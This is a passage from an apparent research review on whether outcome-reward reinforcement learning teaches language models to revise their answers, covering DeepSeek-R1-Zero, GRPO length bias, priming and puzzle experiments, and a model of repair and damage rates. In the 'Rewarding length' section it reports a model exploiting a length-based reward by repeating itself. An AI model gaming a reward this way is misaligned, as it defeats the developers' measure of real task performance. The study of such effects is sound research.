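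That pilot study left out DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. The same team tested the model for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), using R1-Zero's template and 500 maths questions. They counted an answer as reflective only when a keyword search and a second language model both classified it that way. V3-Base gave reflective answers to some of the questions, though R1-Zero did so more often.

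The printed examples vary in how well they support the claim that the base model could already change course. On a question about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and produces a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows, which supports the claim. In another answer, "Aha!" introduces a new trigonometric idea, but the model doesn't revisit any earlier step, so the example shows only that it uses the word.

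How much the reflection helped is less clear. Liu and colleagues found four patterns in Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

- It confirmed a right answer.
- It corrected a wrong idea.
- It replaced a right answer with a wrong one.
- It went round in circles without finishing.

In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers. The researchers conclude that base models are prone to "superficial self-reflection". But with the same template this model solved only 33% of the problems in a comparable test, so most of its phrases of any kind would appear in wrong answers. A model may also reflect more on harder questions, which it gets wrong more often.

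Their test of R1-Zero itself is better designed. For each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, they sampled 100 answers and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison holds the question fixed, but R1-Zero scores 95.9% on a standard set of such maths problems, and reflection can hardly improve accuracy on a question that the model almost always gets right. The result shows that reflection does not reliably indicate a better answer. The test does not measure whether reflection corrected or spoiled an answer, which later studies of "aha" passages do by comparing the answer before and after the change of mind.

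### Why longer answers are weak evidence

Developers often treat growing length as a sign that a model is learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO itself can make answers longer. In its original form, the algorithm divides each output's contribution to training by the number of tokens in that output, so that

push on each token = advantage ÷ length of the output

Each failed attempt at the remainder problem has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore pushes each token down by 0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but by only 0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. A short right answer also gets a stronger upward push per token than a long one, so GRPO favours short right answers and long wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a separate distortion by giving extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong.

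The researchers removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer with either algorithm while the reward was rising. Once the reward rose more slowly, answers kept growing under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers also ended up much shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy held up. So part of the growth in that experiment came from the two divisions.

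It is uncertain whether R1-Zero's answers grew for this reason. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. Formulas do not settle what the code did, though, and Liu and colleagues found the division in five public implementations of a related algorithm whose formula also lacks it. Their own measurements suggest that the bias cannot be the whole explanation. Correct answers grew from about 621 characters in V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero, an eightfold increase, and the bias would on its own make correct answers shorter. (A model that learns to write at length when it is failing might do the same elsewhere, so even this is not conclusive.)

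The same figures cast doubt on DeepSeek's count of reflective words. If answers became about eight times longer while the total number of such words rose five- to sevenfold, the words may not have become more frequent relative to the length of the answers. This comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different sets of questions. The doubt doesn't apply to the word "wait", which rose from almost nothing.

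The earlier pilot study shows how reward design can produce a dramatic-looking curve in answer length. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A well-formatted wrong answer received a reward of 0.1, and a right one received 1. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to stop in time and use the right format, so its answers became shorter. Then it began to get the larger reward by trying more combinations, and its answers became longer. Both changes followed from the two parts of the reward. In another run, on ordinary maths problems, the number of reflective phrases did not track answer length.

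### Planted errors during pretraining

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the AI company Essential AI studied when the ability to correct errors first appears. They tested 40 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, covering three model sizes and different points in pretraining. They used other models to insert small mistakes into correct solutions so that each ended in a wrong answer. They then appended the word "Wait," and let each checkpoint continue. The tests covered maths, code, logic and general knowledge.

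Recovery improved as pretraining went on. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76 across six sets of tasks and was 0.84 on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Even a seven-billion-parameter model produced corrections such as "Wait, we forgot the cow!" early in pretraining, after 198 billion tokens.

Essential AI reports signs of correction in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, but this count is weaker evidence than the rising curves because a single success was enough for a combination to count. One of the task sets contains 8,223 altered solutions, and a checkpoint could pass by recovering from just one of them.

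Those curves are also hard to interpret, because a model that gets better at maths can ignore a faulty solution and solve the problem from scratch. Essential AI counts such a success as "implicit" reflection. It also used another model to identify explicit reflection, which is text that recognises a mistake in the earlier reasoning. On the school maths tasks, success with explicit reflection rose strongly with compute, while success without it showed almost no trend. This supports the view that pretraining was teaching the models to notice and fix errors.

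The researchers also varied the trigger. Without any trigger, the checkpoints still recovered from some errors. With "Wait, I made a mistake", they did much better. Performance with the plain "Wait," fell between the two and closely fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × accuracy when told of a mistake + (1 − *e*) × accuracy with neither a trigger nor explicit reflection

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the model explicitly identifies an error. Suppose a model recovers 70% of the time when a mistake is pointed out and 20% of the time when it isn't. If adding "Wait," leads the model to identify the error in 40% of cases, its accuracy should be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.40. The fit suggests that identifying the error was the bottleneck, as it was for Self-Refine on maths problems.

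Models did worse at correcting their own mistakes. Essential AI built a second test from questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, and gave each checkpoint its own wrong solution followed by "Wait,". At least one correction appeared in 154 of the 240 combinations. With more pretraining, checkpoints pointed out their own errors more often, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. Their ability to fix those errors improved less consistently, and on the general-knowledge task the correlation was only 0.09. The test is hard, because a model is unlikely to fix many answers to questions that every checkpoint of its size got wrong.

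In both tests the experimenters usually supplied the "Wait,", so the results show that a base model can often continue a correction once it has begun. They are much weaker evidence of how often the model would begin one itself, and R1-Zero is interesting because it began corrections unprompted.

### Different starting models

If self-refinement builds on behaviours learned in pretraining, the same reinforcement learning should affect different base models differently. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimpleRL-Zoo* by training ten base models with GRPO. They used roughly 8,000 maths problems per run and rewarded only correct answers, not formatting. They then used GPT-4o, rather than word counts, to identify verification, backtracking and two other habits in the outputs. The categories come from Gandhi and colleagues, who ran their own controlled experiments on what a starting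 model needs.

The table shows six of the ten models. Accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reflective behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of answers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Verification rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
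| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | Verification rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Common at the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Common at the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 | Stayed rare |

All six models gained at least 11 points in accuracy, including the three whose reflective behavior hardly changed, so a large gain does not prove that a model has learned to revise. Longer answers do not prove it either. Mistral-7B-v0.1 produced longer answers, but many of them were gibberish in a mixture of languages.

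Mistral-Small-24B is the best example of emergence in this group. Before training, it rarely checked anything. In one printed example from after training, it substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that the solution fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. This fits the definition of self-correction, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. It is also compatible with Kou and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning seldom introduces the word "wait", since a model can backtrack without using that word.

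Most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5 models, which already reflected before reinforcement learning. A team that examined its model only after training could easily credit reinforcement learning with behavior the base model already had.

The results of DeepSeek's own trials also depended on the starting model. The *Nature* supplement reports that models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME problems. Their answers grew longer, but the extra text became repetitive. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only in models with at least 32 billion parameters, and it advises others to start with large models.

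### From a rare behaviour to a regular one

Training that makes a model revise its answers routinely changes something important, even if the base-model checks show that the behavior existed before training. A model that revises only one answer in a hundred is of little use to anyone who needs it to catch mistakes.

Liu and colleagues, who did the most to cast doubt on the "aha moment", partly accept this. In their pilot study, they describe the overall effect of reinforcement learning as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. On that account, the base model already used the language of self-reflection, and it learned from the reward when and how to use it effectively.

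Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 512 outputs. If V3-Base reflected at even the 0.6% rate that Zhu and colleagues measured in a small Qwen model, about three outputs per step would contain reflection that GRPO could reinforce. V3-Base's actual rate on the training problems may have been different.

Some evidence suggests that training does more than pick out answers the base model could already produce. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts at each competition problem, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If training had only made the best existing answers more common, the base model should have caught up given many attempts, but it remained 13 to 30 points behind. The test does not separate revision from everything else the model learned, and a base model with thousands of attempts might still catch up.

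A larger replication supports both sides of the argument. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model, again without worked solutions from humans. They report that self-verification developed "spontaneously", along with parallel reasoning and a habit of dividing work into numbered steps. After the first stage of training, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. The paper divides training into an early phase of "discovery" and a longer one of "sharpening".

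However, they explain the discovery phase by saying that the base model gives reasoning tokens a very low probability, which training must raise. They describe this as unlocking "dormant pathways", but it is the same as the rare-to-regular account, and it implies that the behaviour was already possible before training.

Design choices also influenced the model's behavior. In the first stage, Tang and colleagues chose a training formula that reinforces longer correct answers more strongly in total, because base models tend to answer briefly. They repeatedly doubled the length limit, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. After that stage, they took the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model trim redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. No human demonstrated verification, since the model produced the examples itself. But the model had then imitated worked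 examples before its next round of reinforcement learning, so reward alone did not produce its final habits.

### Reasoning traces in the pretraining data

These findings don't show where the base models learned to reflect. One source is ordinary writing. People correct themselves in forum posts and lecture notes, and a network that learns to predict such text will learn some of their habits. Essential AI's researchers were surprised to find so much explicit self-reflection in models trained on ordinary web data.

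Text generated by other AI models is a second source. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek states that it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek infers from the amount of maths and code in the data that V3-Base had seen a significant volume of "reasoning trace data", and says that this helped the model generate promising solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

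These traces probably did not come from o1, because V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. But a trace can contain self-reflection even if it did not come from a reasoning model. DeepSeek-Math-7B, from early 2024, already produced the phrase "let's think again".

DeepSeek tried to address the problem with a control run. It applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024. DeepSeek argues that this model could not have seen reasoning trajectories because no reasoning model existed when it was released. After training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 AIME, the figures were 18.1% and 4.6%.

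The run shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve an older model. It does not show whether self-refinement increased, because DeepSeek reports accuracy but no measure of reflection. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Qwen2.5-32B gained 16 points with hardly any change in how often it checked its work, so higher accuracy does not establish that a model reflects more. The August 2024 date rules out copying from o1, but the model could still have learned from human or machine-written text in which the author notices a mistake.

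Newer base models make it even harder to test whether reinforcement learning produces self-refinement. Web pages now contain the output of reasoning models, and some developers deliberately add reasoning traces to the later stages of pretraining. OLMo-3 is the best-documented case, because Kou and colleagues could trace its use of "wait" to mid-training. When a model's training data is closed, outsiders who see the same behavior after reinforcement learning cannot tell which stage produced it.

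An old model's training data excludes the recent traces but still includes ordinary writing in which people correct themselves. A stricter experiment would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on unfiltered text and the other on the same text with self-correction removed, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Filtering every form of self-correction out of trillions of tokens would be difficult, and a model trained on the remaining text might be worse at reasoning for reasons unrelated to the missing self-correction.

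### The four questions applied to R1-Zero

Engineers did not impose the self-refinement loop on R1-Zero at run time. The model writes one continuous chain of thought, and nothing interrupts it to request a review. The template requires reasoning before an answer but does not specify what that reasoning should contain. R1-Zero therefore differs from Self-Refine and from SCoRe, which has a fixed second attempt.

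DeepSeek-R1-Zero saw no examples of revision in supervised fine-tuning, because it skipped that stage. It almost certainly saw some in pretraining, given what DeepSeek says about the pretraining data and what V3-Base wrote without further training. DeepSeek's statement that it did not explicitly teach the model how to reason is fair, but the word "explicitly" is an important qualification.

The reward gave no extra credit for revision. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the model reached it directly or after three revisions, and the format reward depended only on the tags. However, DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which allowed longer chains of thought, and the use of "wait" rose at about the same time.

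Before reinforcement learning, V3-Base already reflected on some problems and at least occasionally changed course. Reinforcement learning made this behaviour more frequent and, judging by the finished model's accuracy, probably more useful. We can't tell from the published counts how much of R1-Zero's improvement came from revisions that fixed mistakes, because neither DeepSeek nor Liu and colleagues measured the repair and damage rates in the model's chains of thought.

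## Training experiments that vary the starting model, the data and the reward

Finished models such as Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in size, pretraining data and much else, so it is hard to tell why one model checks its work and another does not. A cleaner test changes one factor, such as the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning, and keeps the rest the same. Researchers have mostly run such tests on small models and puzzles, where training takes little compute and a program can check every answer.

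### Priming a model that rarely backtracks

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. This is the number game that Liu and colleagues used in their pilot study. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned 0.1. The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than the related GRPO and uses a second network to estimate the reward an unfinished output will earn.

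Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the outputs:

- Verification is checking a result against what the problem requires.
- Backtracking is abandoning an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into smaller steps.
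- Backward chaining is working back from the target to the given numbers.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's scores rose as it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout. Size alone did not explain the difference, because the much larger Llama-3.1-70B also backtracked little.

The researchers then tried supplying the missing behaviours, which they call priming. Before repeating the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to use particular behaviours, always including backtracking. After the reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

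Priming with empty chains of thought, or with placeholder tokens of the same length as the real solutions, left Llama at about 30–35%, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Priming with solutions that ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones, which means Llama had not simply learned from Claude how to get the right answer.

Training on text from outside the game had the same effect. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours, had another model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, this version also matched Qwen on Countdown. A version trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few such behaviours improved little. This experiment is close to the strict test of pretraining data suggested earlier, but it adds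 self-correction to the data instead of removing it.

In models primed with examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common and the other two rarer, although the outcome reward did not depend directly on any of them. Trying combinations and discarding failures is a natural way to play Countdown, so the reward may favour other behaviours on other tasks.

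Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another. A count of reflective words would have shown a decline, even though the model was still rejecting failed attempts.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that a model may need these behaviours at the start to make good use of longer reasoning. Their experiment shows that supplying examples of revision was enough for Llama on this game, but it is weaker evidence that a model must already revise before reinforcement learning. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-Small-24B rarely checked its work at first but learned to do so without priming, although it is about eight times larger than Llama-3.2-3B.

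### Which demonstrations help

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of revision in training examples to find out how much is useful. They used models that had already had general instruction training, and tested them on three puzzles, Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D. In Arc-1D, the model must work out the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another.

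A search program solved each puzzle, and the researchers turned its steps into text with a chosen number of wrong turns. Each wrong turn consists of a false path, a statement that it failed and a return to the last good step. The researchers trained the models to imitate these examples and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The table gives the models' final accuracy in per cent.

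| Puzzle | Wrong turns per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

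Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need examples with more backtracking. The Countdown result is strong because including one wrong turn in each example raised scores by more than 20 points in all three models. The newer Qwen3.5-2B also did best with one wrong turn, scoring 47.6% compared with 35.2% with none. The general trend is less certain because it rests on three puzzles, and the Sudoku scores are erratic. Qwen2.5-3B solved 28.9% of the Sudoku puzzles after training on examples with five wrong turns but none after training on examples with one or ten, which looks more like failed training runs than an effect of backtracking.

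The examples also taught the search program's method, which makes the effect of backtracking harder to isolate. On Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-3B scored 23.4% after reinforcement learning alone and 90.1% when it was first trained on solutions without backtracking, so nearly all of that gain must have come from the method.

On Countdown, the same model scored 47.9% with reinforcement learning alone and 38.9% when it was also trained on flawless example solutions. Without the examples, it made clumsy attempts to correct itself, often by restarting the whole calculation. Imitating flawless solutions may have removed that habit.

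The researchers also read some of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs after reinforcement learning alone. On most of the eight puzzles they tried, the model never went back to revise an earlier step. So without examples of revision, an outcome reward did not reliably teach a model of this size to revise.

Examples made from the model's own wrong attempts were about as useful as correct ones, in line with Gandhi and colleagues' result. But when the researchers shuffled the backtracking examples so that each question was paired with the reasoning for a different one, later reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing.

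It is unclear how far this extends beyond puzzles. In a small test on the MATH benchmark, training a half-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, each with one mistake and recovery added, raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 25.7%. But a much stronger model had rewritten those solutions and may have improved them in other ways.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on different kinds of maths solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually raised scores substantially, including by more than three points on MATH-500, when the solutions were long chains of thought with frequent revision, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. It added almost nothing after fine-tuning on short, conventional solutions.

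They also tried to construct long chains of thought by prompting. A conventional model wrote the solution one step at a time, and OpenAI's o1-mini supplied the reflections. After fine-tuning on these examples and then reinforcement learning, Llama scored 52.4% on MATH-500, compared with 59.4% when the examples came from QwQ. Most of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, which added 4.2 points with the constructed examples and 5.3 with QwQ's. On TheoremQA, which tests the use of scientific theorems, reinforcement learning added 3.4 points with QwQ's examples and nothing with the constructed ones. Both sets of examples contained reflection, so including it does not guarantee a particular result.

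### Models trained from scratch

All the models described so far were trained on large amounts of human writing, which probably included people correcting themselves. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) excluded human writing by training networks from scratch only on puzzles. Their main Countdown network has 17 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3.2-3B.

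The backtracking version of the model learned from the complete record of a search program's work, including every dead end, while the direct version learned from only the steps that led to a solution. The search program solved 57% of the puzzles.

The researchers gave the backtracking version and the direct version equal amounts of computation. The backtracking version used it on one long search, while the direct version made many independent attempts and was credited with solving a puzzle if any attempt was right. The direct version solved more puzzles on Countdown but fewer on Sudoku.

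The researchers attribute the difference to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, so starting again takes little work, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. When they joined two Countdown puzzles into one longer puzzle, the direct version's lead shrank and sometimes disappeared. The comparison depends on having something outside the model that can recognise a right answer among many attempts, which is easy for puzzles but often hard for other tasks.

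Then they applied GRPO to both Countdown networks, with a reward for correct answers only. This raised the backtracking network's score on 200 test puzzles from 51% to nearly 70%, even though GRPO used the same training puzzles as before. The network now solved more puzzles than the search program that had produced its examples. The number of dead ends it tried before finding a solution also stopped tracking the program's, which suggests that it had developed its own search strategy.

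The direct version improved differently. After GRPO, it solved just over 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt, but it could already solve those puzzles before GRPO when given up to 64 attempts. Its attempts also became so similar that extra attempts helped much less than before.

The researchers controlled all the training data for both networks, so we know which one could revise before reinforcement learning. GRPO made that network better at searching and the other better at answering directly, as we would expect if GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that already occurs. But the direct network is an extreme case because its training data contained no abandoned attempts, whereas any model trained on ordinary human writing has been exposed to some.

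### Checkers that reject too many correct steps

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, also trained tiny networks, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The networks solved multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles using only numbers and symbols, with no natural language. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The network proposes a step, such as multiplying by one digit or filling some cells.
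2. It marks the step as right or wrong.
3. If the mark is "wrong", a fixed rule discards the step and the network tries again.
4. In a more elaborate version, too many rejections at one point send the network back to an earlier step.

The networks learned to write the marks by imitating labels from an expert program. The experiment can show whether an outcome reward makes a network check its work more or less often. It cannot show reflection arising by itself, because engineers imposed the loop and supplied the examples of checking.

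Before reinforcement learning, retrying helped only the networks that could check their own steps accurately enough. On multiplication with six- to eight-digit numbers, retrying raised the largest network's accuracy from 65.2% to 76.7% but lowered the smallest one's from 52.7% to 44.6%. The smallest network rejected 37.6% of its correct steps. Going back to earlier steps helped most on Sudoku, where a wrong guess eventually breaks a visible rule. One 4-million-parameter network solved 5.2% of hard puzzles without retries, 16.9% with them and 45.7% when it could also go back.

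GRPO with a reward only for the final answer then raised the accuracy of a 4-million-parameter network on the same multiplication problems from 62.2% to 77.0%. The network became much less strict when checking its steps. The share of correct steps it rejected fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, but the share of wrong steps it accepted rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. Accuracy with retries switched off rose from 56.9% to 73.6%, so most of the improvement came from better first attempts. Retrying added 5.3 points before GRPO and 3.4 points afterwards. On problems with nine or ten digits, accuracy stayed below 3%.

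In another experiment, Yu and colleagues let the network choose whether to check a step. They replaced its verdicts with those of an expert program and added errors at fixed rates. When this checker rejected 10% of correct steps and accepted 10% of wrong ones, the share of steps that the network chose to check rose to 59.8% during GRPO. When the checker rejected 40% of correct steps and still accepted 10% of wrong ones, that share fell to zero.

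This is strong evidence that an outcome reward can make checking more common or eliminate it, depending on whether the checks do more good than harm. Each false alarm uses up one of a limited number of steps, so a network with too many false alarms does better by not checking at all. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs, but a difference between 59.8% and zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

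GRPO made reflection much more frequent in the 4-million-parameter network when the researchers used more random sampling during training, but reflection stayed rare with ordinary sampling. The randomness of sampling is therefore another design choice that can determine whether reflection becomes common without being rewarded directly.

### Rewarding judgement instead of answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, varied the reward. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps on maths problems. They rewarded one version of each model for solving the problems and the other for judging whether its own solutions were right, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

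The table gives three measures before and after training: average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, average answer length, and accuracy in judging solutions written by another model.

| Model | Reward for | Maths accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Judging accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2 | 1,604 | 45.6 → 46.0 |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7 | 1,227 | 45.6 → 62.3 |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5 | 3,273 | 59.8 → 55.2 |
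| 3B | Judging | 29.5 | 1,936 | 59.8 → 65.7 |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9 | 4,458 | 64.5 → 68.8 |
| 7B | Judging | 38.4 | 1,152 | 64.5 → 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge its answers. This fits their results for the two smaller models and DeepSeek's experience with proofs. But the largest model improved at judging by 4.4 points when rewarded only for solving, nearly as much as when rewarded for judging. They did not test anything larger, so their conclusion may hold only for small models.

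More surprisingly, they found that practice in judging improved problem solving about as much as practice in solving did, though practice in solving sometimes helped only a little. In a separate test with majority voting, the smallest model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge. On the 2025 AIME, the largest model did clearly worse after learning to judge, scoring 11.7% compared with 18.1%.

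The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter answers, which the researchers attribute to the models checking their work only when something seems wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the 7-billion-parameter models to continue the solutions. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the untrained model, while training to solve helped only slightly.

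Rewarding judgement improved self-correction, even though the reward did not cover revising an answer and the training added no examples of revision. An ordinary outcome reward had much less effect. When the researchers alternated between the two rewards, average maths accuracy was 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than with the outcome reward alone.

### Rewarding length

A reward can also affect revision by changing the length of the chain of thought. Yeo and colleagues started from models that had learned long chains of thought from QwQ, then trained them with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The chains kept growing until many no longer fit within the 16,000-token limit. Unfinished chains received no reward, and training accuracy eventually fell to near zero.

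The researchers replaced this reward with one that also depended on length. Correct answers still earned more than wrong ones, but short correct answers earned more than long ones, and long wrong answers were penalized less than short ones. They wanted the model to be brief when it could solve a problem and to keep thinking when it could not. Length and accuracy became more stable, and test scores improved. When the reward for a correct answer instead rose with length, the chains of thought grew explosively.

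The original GRPO formula creates a similar preference because it divides by response length. Yeo and colleagues introduced theirs on purpose, but a developer using that version of GRPO could introduce one without noticing.

With more training, the model began to exploit the new reward by repeating itself to make its answers to hard questions longer. At the same time, it used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers had treated as a sign that it was changing approach, so longer answers went with less exploration. The researchers had to add a penalty for repeated phrases.

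With the same number of training examples, a limit of 8,000 tokens gave better results than 4,000 or 16,000. A longer limit allows more revision, but a model may need more training to use it well.

### What puzzles and small models can show

Small experiments are useful for showing that a mechanism can work. Researchers can control all of a network's training data, as Qin and colleagues did, or set the error rate of its checker, as Yu and colleagues did. Nobody can do either with a frontier model. Small experiments can also refute general claims, such as the idea that longer answers always mean more reflection.

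These small-model experiments cannot show how much a large model will revise, or how much it will gain. DeepSeek's method failed on its own smaller models, so a 3-billion-parameter model's failure to backtrack on most puzzles may be weak evidence about a model 200 times its size. A tiny network that learns to accept more wrong steps may also be taking a shortcut that a more capable model would not need.

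Puzzles tend to make revision look easier than it is. A Countdown player can check an attempt by comparing two numbers, but checking a proof can be as hard as writing it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, raising the rate of false alarms from 10% to 40% eliminated checking. The same outcome reward should therefore encourage revision on tasks where a model can judge its work reliably and discourage it on others.

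## Theoretical accounts of why outcome reward could produce self-correction

A short calculation shows when an outcome reward should make revision more common and when it should eliminate revision, as happened with Yu and colleagues' less reliable checker.

### When an outcome reward favours revision

The repair rate and the damage rate each combine how often the model revises with what happens when it does:

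repair rate = *w* × *s*

damage rate = *r* × *b*

Here *w* is the chance that the model revises a wrong draft, and *s* is the chance that such a revision succeeds. For right drafts, *r* is the chance of a revision and *b* is the chance that it breaks the answer. If a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is the final accuracy. With *p* for first-draft accuracy, as before,

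final accuracy = *p* × (1 − *r* × *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *s*

Differentiating this shows which changes raise the reward and by how much. The last column uses *p* = 0.6, *w* = 0.6, *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, which give the repair rate of 0.3 and damage rate of 0.1 from the earlier example.

| Change in behaviour | Effect on accuracy per unit of change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Revising wrong drafts more often | (1 − *p*) × *s* | +0.20 |
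| Revising right drafts more often | −*p* × *b* | −0.30 |
| Succeeding more often when revising wrong drafts | (1 − *p*) × *w* | +0.24 |
| Getting more first drafts right | 1 − *r* × *b* − *w* × *s* | +0.60 |

Raising *w* from 0.6 to 0.7 would make two more answers in 100 correct, and lowering *r* from 0.2 to 0.1 would make three more correct. So the reward favours revising wrong drafts and leaving right ones alone, even though it scores only the final answer.

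Outcome reward can reinforce revision only if the model sometimes revises during training. The network sets *w*, the probability of revising a wrong draft, through an internal score called a logit. Raising that logit increases expected reward at a rate of (1 − *p*) × *s* × *w* × (1 − *w*). The product of the last two factors is 0.25 when the model revises half of its wrong drafts, but only about 0.006, some forty times smaller, at the 0.6% that Zhu and colleagues measured. If the model never revises, the product is zero. A rare habit would therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly, so a sudden rise in revision need not mean that the model has just discovered a new skill. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) similarly interprets the published evidence as training that amplifies an existing tendency.

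Revisions must also succeed sometimes, because the push on *w* is zero when *s* is zero. And the model needs some ability to tell wrong drafts from right ones. If it revises all drafts at the same rate, the two effects add up to 0.20 − 0.30, or −0.10, and the reward discourages revision altogether. For such a model, revision pays only while

*p* < *s* ÷ (*s* + *b*)

which is 0.5 in the example. A model that cannot judge its own drafts might therefore revise more while it is failing most problems, and less as it improves.

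The largest number in the table is for better first drafts. These figures do not measure how easily a network can make each change, but they fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that training on final correctness mostly improved the first answer. They also show that good self-correction weakens the incentive to be right first time, because a wrong first draft loses less reward when the repair rate is higher.

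*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the same arithmetic to repeated rounds on a single question. If the rates stay fixed, accuracy approaches repair rate ÷ (repair rate + damage rate), whatever its starting value. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, an accuracy of 0.6 rises to 0.66, then 0.696, and approaches 0.75. An accuracy of 0.9 falls towards the same level. The formula assumes that each round depends only on the previous answer, whereas a model revising within a chain of thought can use all its earlier attempts.

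### One reward for two skills

Zhao and colleagues try to explain why reinforcement learning teaches a model to judge its answers when imitation often does not. They divide the model's behavior into sampling (writing an attempt) and deciding (stopping or trying again). One network does both, so the division is only a tool for analysis.

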